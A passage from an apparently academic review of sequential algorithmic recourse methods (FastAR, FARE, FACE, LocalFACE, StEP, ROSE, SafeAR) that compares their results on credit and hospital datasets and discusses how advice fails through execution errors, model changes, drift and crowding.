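For nine states, a program can calculate every value exactly, but this soon becomes impossible as the number of states grows. If every numerical feature in German Credit takes just four values, there are about 142 billion states. When Verma and colleagues tried the exact calculation on parts of the data, it took 67 seconds with four features and 24 hours with nine. With eleven features, they stopped it after 25 hours.

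FastAR instead trains a neural network to choose actions, using a standard method called proximal policy optimisation. The program makes many practice runs and shifts the network towards actions that did better than expected. It limits the size of each shift so that one lucky run cannot disrupt what the network has learned. The network learned more from practice runs that started from real people's records than from runs that started from random combinations of features.

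Training took about two hours for German Credit and one hour each for the other two datasets, or 15 to 20 minutes with software that spreads the work across processors. Generating advice for each new person then takes a fraction of a second.

FastAR saves time overall only after enough applicants, and that number depends on the method it replaces. MACE, a solver-based method, took 38 seconds per person on German Credit with a simple classifier, so FastAR would make up for two hours of training after about 190 applicants. A version of DiCE that samples changes at random took 0.17 seconds per person to FastAR's 0.07, so making up the same two hours would take about 72,000 applicants. A lender would also have to train a new policy whenever it replaced the classifier.

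### Tests on three datasets

Verma and colleagues trained a small neural network as the classifier for each dataset and sought recourse for the people it refused: 257 in German Credit, 7,229 in Adult and 5,363 in Credit Default. FastAR could take up to 50 actions per person. They compared it with nine other approaches, including a greedy policy that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The table shows results for FastAR, the greedy policy and the random version of DiCE. A feature counts as changed if it differs between the first and last states.

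| Dataset | Method | Validity | Features changed | Constraints kept | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | FastAR | 97.3% | 1.22 | 100% | 0.07 |
| | Greedy | 49.8% | 1.81 | 100% | 4.59 |
| | DiCE (random) | 100% | 1.93 | 93.4% | 0.17 |
| Adult | FastAR | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.015 |
| | Greedy | 97.7% | 1.18 | 95.0% | 0.27 |
| | DiCE (random) | 100% | 1.64 | 90.0% | 0.22 |
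| Credit Default | FastAR | 99.9% | 1.008 | 100% | 0.051 |
| | Greedy | 65.1% | 1.25 | 99.9% | 4.67 |
| | DiCE (random) | 100% | 2.33 | 97.7% | 0.39 |

Comparing FastAR with the greedy policy shows how much looking ahead helps. The greedy policy failed to find recourse for half the people in German Credit and a third of those in Credit Default, so learning clearly helped there. On Adult it did nearly as well as FastAR, which suggests that for most people in that dataset the next good step is obvious. The greedy policy was slower because it had to try every possible action before each step.

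Little can be learned from FastAR's perfect record on constraints, because Verma and colleagues gave it the constraints. These were that age and education cannot fall and that more education raises age or, for German Credit, that age and job level cannot fall. DiCE's random version and MACE received only the list of immutable features, and some of the other methods couldn't accept even that. But the validity comparison is, if anything, unfair to FastAR, since a method that can make people younger has more ways to reach the desired prediction.

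German Credit has few refused applicants, so Verma and colleagues also sought recourse for people in the training data. The policy had therefore probably been trained on the records of some of the 257 people.

### One feature, pushed repeatedly

Each FastAR action changes one feature, apart from side effects. A plan that changes only one feature between its start and its end therefore repeats the same kind of step, unless it made other changes and then undid them, which would lower its reward. On Adult, practically every plan changed only one feature. On Credit Default, successful plans changed 1.008 features on average, so at most about 45 of some 5,360 could have changed a second feature. On German Credit, at least 78% of the plans changed only one.

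A plan that only raises the same number repeatedly has no meaningful order. It is a one-step counterfactual explanation with a single changed feature, split into smaller steps. Side effects hardly mattered either. On Adult, the only side effect in the rules was that education raises age, and a plan that used it would have changed two features. The results therefore show that FastAR moves people across a decision boundary quickly and reliably, but they barely test its ability to combine different actions, which was the reason for using a Markov decision process.

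Verma and colleagues argue that sequences let a person concentrate on a few features at a time, and that discrete steps are closer to what people do than one continuous jump. They also cite a study of people's preferences, which a later section covers. Both arguments are reasonable, but FastAR's plans give them little support. When a plan changes only one feature in total, a one-step explanation lets the person concentrate just as well. Discrete steps are closer to real life only if a person can do them, and people often can't act on a step like "increase this feature."

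This is largely due to the datasets, and newer tests have the same weakness. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, Ahmed and colleagues found that 12 of the 22 methods that produced answers for a linear classifier changed exactly one feature for everyone they helped. Their benchmark includes neither FastAR nor the program-like policies described next. It measures validity, distance, number of features changed, plausibility and running time, none of which depends on the intermediate steps.

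### Policies written as programs

De Toni, Lepri and Passerini (2023), in *Synthesizing explainable counterfactual policies for algorithmic recourse with program synthesis*, also noticed that a couple of actions are usually enough to change the decision in German Credit and Adult, so they built two synthetic datasets that need longer plans. Their method, FARE, also learns one policy for many people, but can then turn it into a program that a person can read.

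FARE starts from a library of functions such as "change income", each with possible amounts, preconditions and a cost. As in Naumann and Ntoutsi's method, the cost of an action depends on what the person has already done. In one of their illustrations, reaching the same goal costs 15 with the actions in a good order and 28 in a bad one. The policy repeatedly chooses a function and an amount until it chooses "stop". A plan that changes the decision earns 1 point, multiplied by a number below 1 for each action, so shorter plans earn more.

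A network that guesses at random rarely finds a working plan, so FARE combines it with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible next actions and concentrates on promising branches. The network's guesses guide where the search looks first. The search usually improves on these guesses, and the network then trains to imitate the improved choices. The search also penalizes costly actions and repeated use of the same function, which discourages plans like most of those FastAR produced.

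To make the policy readable, De Toni and colleagues collect 250 plans from the trained system and draw a graph with one node for each function and an arrow between two nodes wherever a plan made that move. At each node they fit a decision tree that predicts the next action from the person's features. The conditions along a path through the tree give the reason for the action, such as "income above 5,000 and a bachelor's degree". The resulting program recommends actions without querying the classifier.

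They tested 100 people per dataset:

| Dataset | FARE | Readable program | Network without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| Adult | 93% | 66% | 0% |
| Synthetic | 98% | 99% | 59% |
| Synthetic, longer plans | 92% | 87% | 0% |

The last column shows that without the search, the network found no working plan in three of the four datasets, so even after training, finding plans depends mostly on the search. The readable program does far better than the network alone because it copies the plans that the search found. It did poorly on Adult because it had too few examples for so many features. More examples raised its validity but made its reasons longer, and these already averaged 6.5 conditions on Adult, compared with about 3 on the other datasets.

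De Toni and colleagues compared FARE with Naumann and Ntoutsi's genetic search, which took about 693 seconds per person. FARE took less than a second per person, and training it once for everyone took roughly as long as one genetic search. The genetic search rarely found plans of more than two actions, while FARE found plans of up to five, and FARE's advantage was largest on the synthetic data. FARE's plans had a higher average cost, partly because it solved harder cases, but the difference was much smaller among people whom every method could help.

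These results are better evidence than FastAR's that a learned policy can combine different actions. But De Toni and colleagues wrote the decision rules themselves for the datasets that needed long plans. The actions are also still renamed features. The German Credit library lets a person switch from "unskilled" to "highly skilled" in one action, or change the purpose of the loan from a business to a car. The synthetic library includes "change relation", with "widow/er" among the options. A reason attached to such a step would explain when the program recommends it, but would not make the step possible or wise.

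### Later policies

Recent work has mostly refined the training. Saleem, Raza and Williams (2026), in *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation*, add the classifier's current decision to the state. Their baseline lacks this input and closely resembles FastAR, but it omits the causal constraints and gives rewards only at the end of an episode. Adding the decision raised validity by 1 to 8 percentage points across seven datasets, for example from 91% to 97% on German Credit and from 88% to 95% on Adult. DiCE reached 100% validity on all six datasets where they ran it.

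The improvement probably matters little for recourse. Saleem and colleagues train the policy on people from both classes to reverse whichever decision each person received, so information about which way the decision must change is useful. In recourse, everyone starts out refused and remains so until the plan succeeds, so this information would be the same at every step and would not help the policy.

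Their sequences of steps are also not always plans that a person would follow. On several datasets, each step changes a numeric feature by one hundredth of its range, and no feature affects another. A change of 15 hundredths therefore takes the program 15 search steps, but a person would make it all at once. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) uses tree search similarly, with a language model proposing several changes at a time. Its method returned more options than DiCE, but DiCE changed fewer features and searched faster.

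*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) instead trains a policy to give advice that stays valid over time, a problem covered in a later section.

*Follow the Herd* replaces the hand-written transitions with a generative model, trained on people's year-by-year histories, that predicts where someone in a given state is likely to be a year later. The method steers these predictions towards approval and can repeat the process for several years. On a synthetic loan dataset, it found one-year routes for about half the people at a cost limit of 2, while the rival methods found almost none. With seven steps and a limit of 8, it found routes for 90%. Most of that cost is time, since the cost function adds one point for each year of waiting.

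In one case, the lender refuses a 29-year-old software developer. The program's plan has her approved at 30, in the same job, with $127,000 in the bank instead of $83,000. DiCE would have her become a scientist with more education, without getting any older. The program's plan is far more believable, but it mostly forecasts what would have happened to her anyway. The histories are also artificial. The researchers wrote the rules for how people's lives change in all three datasets. The model recovered those rules, but whether it could learn them from real lives remains open.

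## Paths built from the records of other people

*Follow the Herd* uses histories that track the same people over several years, but most datasets in recourse research, such as German Credit and Adult, have only one record per person. Another family of methods builds paths from these single records by linking different people. The reasoning is that if past applicants have occupied every position between a refused applicant and an accepted one, the refused applicant can probably pass through those positions too.

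### A graph of past applicants

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, also object that the nearest accepted state may be out of reach. Their method, FACE, treats each record in the training data as a point. It joins two points if the distance between them is below a chosen limit and the change breaks no hand-written rule, such as that nobody gets younger. Each link has a cost:

cost of a link = −ln(density halfway between the two people) × distance between them

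Density estimates how common people with a given set of features are, so a link through a thinly populated region gets a higher weight. The user sets a minimum approval score and a minimum density for the target. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route through a network, then finds the path with the lowest total weight to a record that meets both minimums.

Suppose the invented bank has records of four past applicants, B to E, who all owed $20,000, as the refused applicant (A) does:

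| Record | Income | Years in the job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40,000 | 1 | 3 | Refused |
| B | $40,000 | 2 | 4 | Refused |
| C | $40,000 | 3 | 5 | Refused |
| D | $55,000 | 1 | 6 | Approved |
| E | $50,000 | 3 | 7 | Approved |

Count $10,000 or one year as one unit, add up the changes, and join people who are at most 1.5 units apart. With invented densities, that gives four links:

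| Link | Distance | Density halfway | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | 1.5 | 0.02 | 5.87 |
| A to B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| C to E | 1 | 0.3 | 1.20 |

Going straight to D is half as far as going to E, but it crosses a region where the bank has seen almost nobody, around one year in the job and an income of $47,500. The route through B and C to E has a weighted length of 2.81, less than half that of the direct route to D. FACE therefore recommends that she stay in her job for two more years and then get a $10,000 raise.

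That is more than she needs. A $5,000 raise after the same two years would give her 6 points, and so would the $10,000 raise after one year. FACE cannot suggest either option, because its paths can end only at a record and the bank has no record of anyone with those combinations.

Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on a two-feature toy dataset and on images of handwritten digits, where the path from a zero to an eight passed through other zeros. On the toy data, FACE found no path when the distance limit was tight and a bad path when it was loose.

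### People with no neighbours

If C had never applied to the bank, the applicant's route would break, because B and E are 2 units apart, and only the leap to D would remain. If the distance limit were also 1, she could reach only B, whom the bank refused, and FACE would return nothing, even though her finances and the bank's rule were the same.

Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024) show in *FACEGroup* that such a graph can split into separate components, and that a person can reach only the targets in her own component. They use the split to compare groups such as men and women, which a later section discusses.

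*Simple Steps to Success* (Hamer, Perello and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of FACE with three classifiers on each of three datasets. On two of the datasets, FACE found a path for only 45% to 64% of refused people. These figures are for a fairly loose distance limit of 3, on features scaled by their standard deviations. With a limit of 1, some tests found no successful paths.

Loosening the limit also has a drawback, because the paths become short. With a limit of 3, FACE's paths averaged between 1 and 2.2 steps. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about borrowers in financial distress, FACE helped at least 93% of people, but almost every path was a single jump to a real person's record, which amounts to one-step advice.

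Ahmed and colleagues got better results for FACE, with 84% to 96% validity on COMPAS and a credit dataset, so the failure rate depends heavily on the data and settings.

Large datasets don't necessarily help, because storing a number for every pair of records takes a lot of memory. In *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025) report that this takes close to 80 gigabytes for 100,000 records. Researchers therefore often run FACE on a sample. Valero-Leal and colleagues used 1,000 records per graph, and *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* also used a fraction of its data. A random sample may include few or no people with unusual circumstances, so sampling probably leaves more applicants isolated.

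### Searching only the nearby records

Small, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*, criticize FACE because it leaves out people in sparse regions, needs the whole dataset, and finds a feasible path to a target without considering feasibility when choosing the target. The last criticism seems overstated. FACE can require a minimum density at the target, and it compares targets by the cost of reaching them, which is why it selected E over D.

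Their own method, LocalFACE, has three stages:

1. **Explore** finds a target. The program looks up the records nearest to the person and picks one that combines a high approval score with a short distance. It moves part of the way there, adjusting for the direction of its recent steps, and repeats this until the classifier accepts the position it has reached.
2. **Exploit** builds a small graph leading to that target. It adds one nearby record at a time, favouring records that lie in the right direction across well-populated ground. It links two records if the density between them is high enough, however far apart they are.
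3. **Enhance** runs Dijkstra's algorithm on the small graph.

Small and colleagues tested this approach on a model that predicts whether a patient is ready to leave intensive care, using records from a Bristol hospital and an American database. At each step, their program read the 50 nearest records, which they put at 0.28% of the training data. It found a path for all 2,806 test patients, taking 0.45 seconds on average. For each of three example paths, it read between 1.27% and 5.18% of the training data in total.

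One of these paths, for a patient on a ventilator with a high temperature, lowered the patient's temperature and blood bicarbonate and ended ventilation, which makes clinical sense. Another was for a patient whom doctors had discharged successfully, contrary to the model's prediction. It included a shorter stay in intensive care, which nobody can arrange after the fact, and at the sixth step it briefly put the patient back on a ventilator. Small and colleagues reply that doctors sometimes have to put patients back on ventilators, and that the shorter stay might prompt a doctor to reflect. That supports using the path as an aid to reflection, but it would be a poor plan. The steps are also changes in measurements, and the data did not include the treatments that would produce them.

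LocalFACE only partly fixes FACE's faults. Dropping the distance limit helps people who are far from the nearest record, but requiring a minimum density can exclude the same people, because records are sparse around them. Every test patient got a path, so the minimum excluded none of them, but a stricter one could.

The program also only partly solves the privacy problem. It reads few records for each person, but it needs an index of the whole dataset to find them, so the hospital must still keep all the records. The small graph consists of real patients' records, so a path through it can reveal another patient's full set of measurements. The journal version, Small, Clark and colleagues (2025), still presents privacy as a main advantage. Reading less data also exposes less of the model, which is covered in the section on disclosure.

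The target is reachable by construction, which is an improvement, and it need not be an existing record. But the search stops at the first accepted position it finds, which may not be the easiest to reach.

Valero-Leal and colleagues do more to fix the first two faults. They use the records only to train a density model and then plan routes with that model, so the program needs no records when it gives advice. Routes can cross sparse regions, but doing so raises their cost. On 15 synthetic datasets, their main version found lower-cost routes than FACE, even when FACE used the true density. One intermediate stop was usually enough, and a straight line was enough when the penalty for sparse regions was low.

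### A direction at each step

StEP, the method that Hamer and colleagues propose, does without a graph. It sorts the training records into clusters and gives the person one direction for each cluster:

direction = sum over accepted people in the cluster of (their features − hers) × α(distance)

The weight α decreases with distance, so nearby people count for more. In the experiments, it was constant up to a distance of 0.5 and 1 / distance² beyond that. The person moves some way in a direction she chooses, comes back with her new data, and gets new directions, repeating this until the classifier accepts her.

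With D and E in separate clusters, the applicant gets one direction towards each. If they were in the same cluster, she would get a single direction of 0.87 units of income for every 0.4 years, or about $22,000 more income per year of waiting. That direction points between D and E, towards no actual person.

Hamer and colleagues prove that their formula is the only one that meets six conditions. One is that the direction changes smoothly with the data, but Fokkema and colleagues showed that for some classifiers, no advice that changes smoothly can help everyone. Their example of a firm with a turnover of $3 million illustrates the problem. If equal numbers of approved firms are at equal distances above and below it, their effects cancel and the direction is zero. Putting the two groups in separate clusters gives the firm two directions, much like the set of explanations that Fokkema and colleagues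 suggest.

Another condition is that refused people's records have no influence. This prevents a large group of refused people from pushing the applicant away from approval, but it also leaves the formula without a check on whether anyone has occupied the positions along the way.

In the main tests each person got three routes. The ranges below cover the three classifiers:

| Dataset | StEP: people with at least one working route | StEP: routes that work | FACE: routes that work |
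|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Default | 100% | 84–100% | 45–54% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 98–100% | 70–99% | 93–98% |
| Adult | 89–100% | 47–56% | 63–64% |

StEP gives a clearly larger share of people at least one working route than FACE does. But on the Adult dataset, a person who picks one of StEP's three directions has only about an even chance that it leads to approval, and she finds out by following it. FACE shows her either a complete path or nothing, so she doesn't waste time on a direction that fails.

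StEP's routes ended much closer to the person than DiCE's counterfactuals, with average distances of 7.1 and 35.3 on Credit Default with a logistic regression. FACE's average was 4.5, but only among the 54% of people it could help. StEP needed an average of 7.4 steps on Credit Default and 15.9 on Give Me Some Credit, so a person might have to come back for advice many times. When Hamer and colleagues added random deviations of up to half the length of each step, the share of people who reached approval hardly changed.

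Some of StEP's failures came from the clusters. On Give Me Some Credit, only 8% of the people whom the logistic regression accepted in the training data were 59 or younger. One cluster represented an older, retired population, and because people cannot change their age at will, StEP consistently failed to get younger people there. Outliers in a cluster can also skew its direction.

StEP still needs the whole dataset, though it never shows anyone an individual record. Adding random noise to a direction can make it differentially private, meaning that including or removing any one person's record would barely affect the result. That guarantee applies to the version without clusters, and it weakens with every direction given, so three directions at each of seven steps would weaken it 21 times.

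### Whether one person can follow the chain

FACE and LocalFACE both assume that one person can follow a path built from other people's records. In the bank's records, B, C and E are three different people, who may never have been in one another's positions. C may have had a permanent contract, while the applicant's ends next year. Records showing three years in the job come only from people whose jobs lasted that long. E may have earned $50,000 from the start.

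Density measures how many people are in a position, not how many pass through it. A position can be crowded because people get stuck there, and FACE would treat it as easy to move through. *Follow the Herd* avoids this by basing its costs on counts of people's moves, but this requires their histories. Density can also make a move look harder than it is. If few people earn $47,500, going from $40,000 to $55,000 looks hard, even though a single raise can take the applicant there directly.

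FACE's links also have the same weight in both directions, so losing a year of service adds as much to a path's length as gaining one unless somebody writes a rule against it. Such rules can be loose. In the intensive-care study, a patient's path could run through people up to about 25 years older or younger.

The chain gives some assurance that each stop is possible, since somebody has been there, which a one-step counterfactual from Wachter and colleagues' formula does not. But the applicant needs evidence that people can move from one stop to the next, and the chain doesn't provide it. Poyiadzi and colleagues left the comparison with people's real changes to future work, and Small and colleagues did the same with the comparison to patients' completed paths.

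The closest thing to a test is *TraCE* (Clark, Small and colleagues, 2023), which followed real intensive-care patients over time. It used 1,000 hospital stays, half ending in discharge home and half in death. At each point in a stay, a program found three nearby records of patients ready for discharge and three of patients who died. It then scored the patient's next actual change from −1 to 1, with higher scores for moving towards the first group and away from the second.

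Patients who went home averaged 0.082 and patients who died averaged −0.030. The difference is too large to put down to chance, so the records of discharged patients point roughly the right way. But both averages are close to zero, so even patients who recovered moved mostly sideways relative to these targets. Clark and colleagues expected this, because patients are not ready to leave for most of their stay. The test covers only the direction of each change, not whether recovering patients pass through the intermediate records that a FACE path would have listed.

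## What goes wrong while a plan is being carried out

Suppose the invented bank's applicant follows her plan exactly. She moves to the $55,000 job, repays $5,000 and reapplies with a score of 6.5. Meanwhile, the bank has raised its threshold from 6 to 7, so it refuses her again. One full year in the new job would raise her score to 7.5, enough for approval, at a further cost of 4 on the expert's list. A second $5,000 repayment would instead raise it to 8 at a further cost of 3, if she had the money.

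Her plan was valid when she got it, but only on the assumption that she would follow it exactly and nothing else would change. A real plan takes months or years, and in that time she may also fall short on a step or find that the bank has already lent its money to other applicants.

### Errors that add up

The new job might pay $53,000 instead of $55,000, and she might manage to repay only $4,500. Either shortfall alone would leave her above the original threshold of 6, with a score of 6.1 or 6.35 respectively, but both together would put her below it, at 5.95.

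Most research on imperfect execution adds a single random error to the end state, as large for a $500 raise as for a $50,000 one. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds*, let errors build up instead. In their model, each action takes the person to a random state near the one she was aiming for, and she starts the next action from there. She is more likely to land on a combination of features that is common in the data than on a rare one. The error tends to grow with the size of the action:

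variance of the error = σ² × (size of the action ÷ size of a standard action)

Here σ² is the error variance for a standard action, and the variances of independent errors add. If each standard action shifts the applicant's final score by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and she aims half a point above the threshold, her chance of refusal is 16% after one action, 24% after two and 31% after four.

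By this formula, though, splitting a change into smaller steps adds no error, because two half-size actions have the same total variance as one full-size action. She therefore faces about as much error if she is told only the end state as she does if she follows an ordered plan to reach it.

Xuan and colleagues' method, ROSE, trains a policy much as FastAR does, and gives the large reward only for end states that the classifier would still accept in more than 75% of noisy attempts. To test it, they simulated each person's plan 1,000 times with accumulating errors. If a method gave only an end state, the simulated person made the changes in random order. The table shows how often the person was refused at the end. CROCO is a method designed to withstand a single error at the end.

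| Method | German Credit | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 75% | 68% | 67% |
| DiCE | 32% | 45% | 31% |
| FastAR | 51% | 51% | 5% |
| CROCO | 25% | 26% | 5% |
| ROSE | 23% | 4% | 1% |

FastAR gives ordered plans, while DiCE gives end states. FastAR failed more often than DiCE on two datasets and far less often on the third, so ordering the steps doesn't seem to determine how often a plan fails. FastAR's plans require very little change, so they probably stop just past the decision boundary, where a small error in carrying them out can lead to refusal.

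ROSE's plans are safer but take more effort. On Adult, they required more than twice as much change as FastAR's (0.22 against 0.09, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1). On German Credit, ROSE found a plan for only 71% of people. If 77% of those plans survive the errors, about 55% of refused people would be approved. The figure for DiCE is higher, at 68%, because it found an answer for everyone, but those answers required twice as much change as ROSE's and spread it over nearly eight features instead of two.

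Xuan and colleagues chose the size of the errors instead of measuring how far applicants stray from advice. Their simulated person also continues with the listed actions no matter what has gone wrong, so the test cannot show whether changing the plan after an error would help.

### Actions that can backfire

Some actions can leave a person worse off. *SafeAR* (Wu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a refused applicant with three routes to a loan. Buying a house changes only one feature, but the attempt has a 70% chance of failing each month, so it takes 3.3 months on average. Changing jobs takes 1.5 months on average but carries a 10% chance of unemployment. Studying part-time and then saving more takes 2.2 months on average, and 98% of the time it takes no more than three. The times are unrealistically short, but the example shows a familiar conflict, in which the route that is quickest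 on average also has the worst possible outcome of the three.

The method looks for a policy with a low value of

average total cost + β × standard deviation of the total cost

where β stands for how much the person dislikes risk. For the bank's applicant, imagine a one-in-ten chance that the new employer lets her go, and that recovering from this would cost 20 on top of the plan's 8. The plan then costs 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Three more years in her present job cost 12, and suppose that route is certain. With β at 0 the program recommends the job change, and with β above one third it recommends staying.

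The program computes its policy backwards from the last of 12 steps. Because it chooses greedily at each step, it may miss the best policy overall. As with FastAR, someone who loses her job can consult the policy again.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on the Adult and German Credit datasets. On both, raising β from 0 to 0.5 cut the variance of the cost by more than a third and raised the average cost by only 3%. The cautious policies changed slightly more features and ended further from the starting point, so the nearest accepted state is not necessarily the safest target.

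Caution raised the average cost much more for some people. For one German Credit applicant, it rose from 2.48 to 2.81 at β = 0.5 and to 3.87 at β = 0.75. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.75 gave this applicant no further protection against high costs. With 95% confidence, the applicant's cost would stay below 7 at β = 0, below 5 at β = 0.5, and below 5.4 at β = 0.75. The standard deviation counts unusually low costs as risk too, so a very cautious policy can give up low-cost outcomes without avoiding high-cost ones.

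All these figures depend on success probabilities that Wu and colleagues set by hand, such as a lower chance of completing a PhD than a bachelor's degree.

### A new rule, or new circumstances

A bank can change its rule by retraining the model as well as by moving the threshold. If new data led the invented bank to raise the weight on debt from 3 to 3.5, the applicant's finished plan would score 11 − 5.25 = 5.75, which fails even at the old threshold. One defence, which *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* credits to Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), is to plan for the worst model within a chosen range. To pass with any debt weight up to 3.5, the applicant would have to repay about $5,715, compared with a minimum of about $3,333 under the current weights.

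Advice can also stop working when the rule stays the same, because people's circumstances change. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. For example, the applicant might need a year to find the better job, while rising living costs add $2,000 to her debt. After repaying $5,000, she would owe $17,000 and score 11 − 5.1 = 5.9.

De Toni and colleagues prove that the best action stays the best over time if the process that generates people's features is stationary, meaning that its averages and variability don't change. Otherwise, the best action can depend on when the person carries it out. A fixed safety margin doesn't solve this problem, because for any margin there is some trend that will eventually make the action fail. It is also impossible to calculate exactly how an action will affect a particular person at a later date, unless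 her features develop without any randomness.

Researchers have proposed forecasting the range of states the person may be in when she acts, then choosing an action that works across that range. To test this, they added trends to three datasets and trained a forecasting model on the first 50 time steps. The table shows the share of recommendations that worked on the loan data at different time steps. Both rival methods include a safety margin.

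| Method | Step 50 | Step 60 | Step 70 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step advice, features treated as independent | 91% | 54% | 57% | 17% |
| Causal advice based on similar people | 78% | 60% | 61% | 39% |
| Causal advice based on a forecast | 82% | 89% | 84% | 72% |

Income was the feature that drifted, and the forecasting method recommended changing it, while the other methods mostly did not. The forecasting method averaged 72% at step 100, but its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points.

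The forecasting method had less of an advantage on the other datasets. On Adult, the trend did little harm, and one-step advice with the same margin still worked 93% of the time at step 100. On COMPAS, the model underestimated the trend, and by step 100 the forecasting method's success rate had fallen to 78%, compared with 87% for a causal method. De Toni and colleagues could not check any of this against real applicants, because banks seldom publish their records of people reapplying.

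Recalculating the advice when the person comes back can work. De Toni and colleagues call it "simply not possible", because the new advice takes time to follow and may expire too. That danger is real, but they overstate it. The bank's applicant started three points short. When she returns with 6.5 points against a threshold of 7, she needs only another half a point, so the second round is shorter and leaves less time for things to change. She would be stuck only if the requirements kept rising as fast as she could meet them.

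### Too many people reaching the same score

Advice can also fail because many people follow it. *Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell and colleagues, 2023) simulates a lender with money for only 10 loans a round. The 10 applicants with the highest scores get loans and leave, and the lender tells everyone else to reach the lowest successful score. If 12 people do so and 4 newcomers score higher still, at most 6 of the 12 can get a loan. The paper defines recourse reliability as the share of people who get a loan after reaching the score they were given, which here is at most 50%.

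The simulations started with 100 applicants and ran for 50 rounds, with 8 to 12 newcomers in each. In one version, everyone who acted on the advice hit the target exactly. Reliability was close to zero when each refused person had at least a 50% chance of acting and about nine or more newcomers arrived per round, partly because so many people had tied scores.

The reliability of the advice varied widely when people could overshoot or undershoot the target. When there were fewer new applicants than loans, the threshold could gradually fall. The advice was then reliable, but people who followed it had done more than they needed to. Applicants would want the threshold to stay level, but it rarely did.

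*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* makes this simulation more realistic. In its version, some people give up, some features are harder to change than others, and those who persist may wait several rounds before reapplying. One trained policy chooses the score that refused people should aim for, and another recommends changes that reach it, favouring the easier ones. A lender using this method could put an expiry date on its letters, as Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggested.

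Aiming for the last threshold worked for only about 40% of those who completed the advice. The trained policies could raise this to about 95%, but only by setting targets that fewer people reached. When the advice had to hold for five rounds instead of one, even fewer people could complete it at the same level of reliability. Adding a fixed margin to the last threshold also improved reliability, but in all four settings more people gave up or fell short than with a learned target.

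Reliability does not measure how many people get loans. The lender accepts the same number each round whatever it advises, so a higher target cannot get more people accepted. It makes acceptance more reliable for those who reach the target because fewer people reach it. This saves effort only if those who would fall short give up early instead of after months of trying.

Having several lenders can sometimes relieve the crowding. In *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025) imagine a central planner who knows what every refused person would have to do to satisfy each lender, and who assigns people to lenders with limited places. They give each person a benefit that shrinks as the effort required of that person rises. They compare the total benefit with an ideal in which everyone uses the lender that is easiest for them to satisfy.

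With 200 people, 15 lenders and places spread unevenly among the lenders, the best assignment achieved 84% of the ideal on credit data and 83% on COMPAS. Both figures rose to 100% when places could move freely between lenders, and to 95% and 93% when such moves were penalized.

The 100% was guaranteed because there were as many places as people, and the planner could give each lender exactly as many places as there were people who preferred it. The experiment therefore deals with people being pushed to a less suitable lender, not with a shortage of loans like the one Fonseca and colleagues simulate. The percentages also depend on how steeply the benefit falls as cost rises, so 84% does not mean that people had to work 16% harder. It is also hard to see who would act as planner among competing banks.

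### Doing part of the advice and reapplying

People sometimes reapply before making all the recommended changes. Zhou (2023), in *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations*, gives the example of someone who can pay off only two of four credit cards. Another person might hope that a raise of $800 a month will be enough when the recommended raise was $1,000, or mistake a list of required changes for a list of options.

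Zhou models partial completion as a loop in which the person goes part of the way towards the recommended state, reapplies and, if refused, gets new advice based on her new position. Stopping short can save effort, since many methods recommend states well inside the accepted region. It takes no extra effort if the new advice leads to the same end state.

Zhou proves that the end state stays the same if the method always finds the truly nearest accepted state, or the nearest one on a fixed list. Each move towards that state reduces the distance to it by the full length of the move. The distance to any other state can't fall by more than that, so the original state remains the nearest.

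Approximate searches don't guarantee that someone who keeps following their recommendations will ever be approved. In one of Zhou's examples, a mortgage lender approves people with $10,000 in savings and $1,000 of debt, and also people with $40,000 in savings and $4,000 of debt. A gradient search gives someone with $20,000 in savings and $2,000 of debt the higher pair as a target. She reapplies when she is halfway there, with $30,000 and $3,000, and the search now gives her the lower pair. Going halfway to that target returns her to where she started, and this cycle can repeat forever.

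The bank's applicant could lose a year in a similar way. A randomised search might first recommend that she stay in her job for three more years. When she reapplies after one year, with 4 points, the search might instead recommend that she change jobs and repay $5,000. She would then lose the year of tenure she gained by waiting.

Zhou measured the effect of completing only part of a recommended change on the Adult and German Credit datasets, using three search methods from the DiCE software. On Adult, when people chose somewhat randomly among 20 options each time, those who went 30% or 50% of the way before reapplying spent up to 80% more total effort under two of the methods than people who followed the advice in full. On German Credit, under the same two methods, people spent less total effort the smaller the part they completed, probably because the recommended states were further inside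 the accepted region than necessary. Most people who went at least 30% of the way each time eventually got approval.

The model fits changes in numbers better than actions, because nobody can change employers by 30%. Zhou did not test ordered plans, where stopping midway carries a different risk because an early step may lower the score before later steps raise it. The man who earned $20,000 after five years in his job fell from 3 points to 1 by changing employers, and he would need two years in the new job to get back to 3.

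### Whether longer plans suffer more

Multi-step plans might suffer more from these problems because they take longer, or less because people can revise them midway. The evidence better supports the first view, provided that "longer" refers to time and the amount of change. In Xuan and colleagues' work, errors grow with the total change, regardless of how many steps it is divided into. In De Toni and colleagues' experiment, the loan advice mostly became less effective over time, even though all of it recommended a single set of changes. One-step advice to get a new job and reduce debt takes as long to carry out as a plan with the same content, but the plan makes the delay explicit.

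The best evidence for revising plans comes from Wu and colleagues. In their simulations, actions could fail, but their policies still led to approval within 12 steps in over 99% of attempts on Adult and in all attempts on German Credit. However, they did not compare these policies with fixed lists of steps under the same odds of failure.

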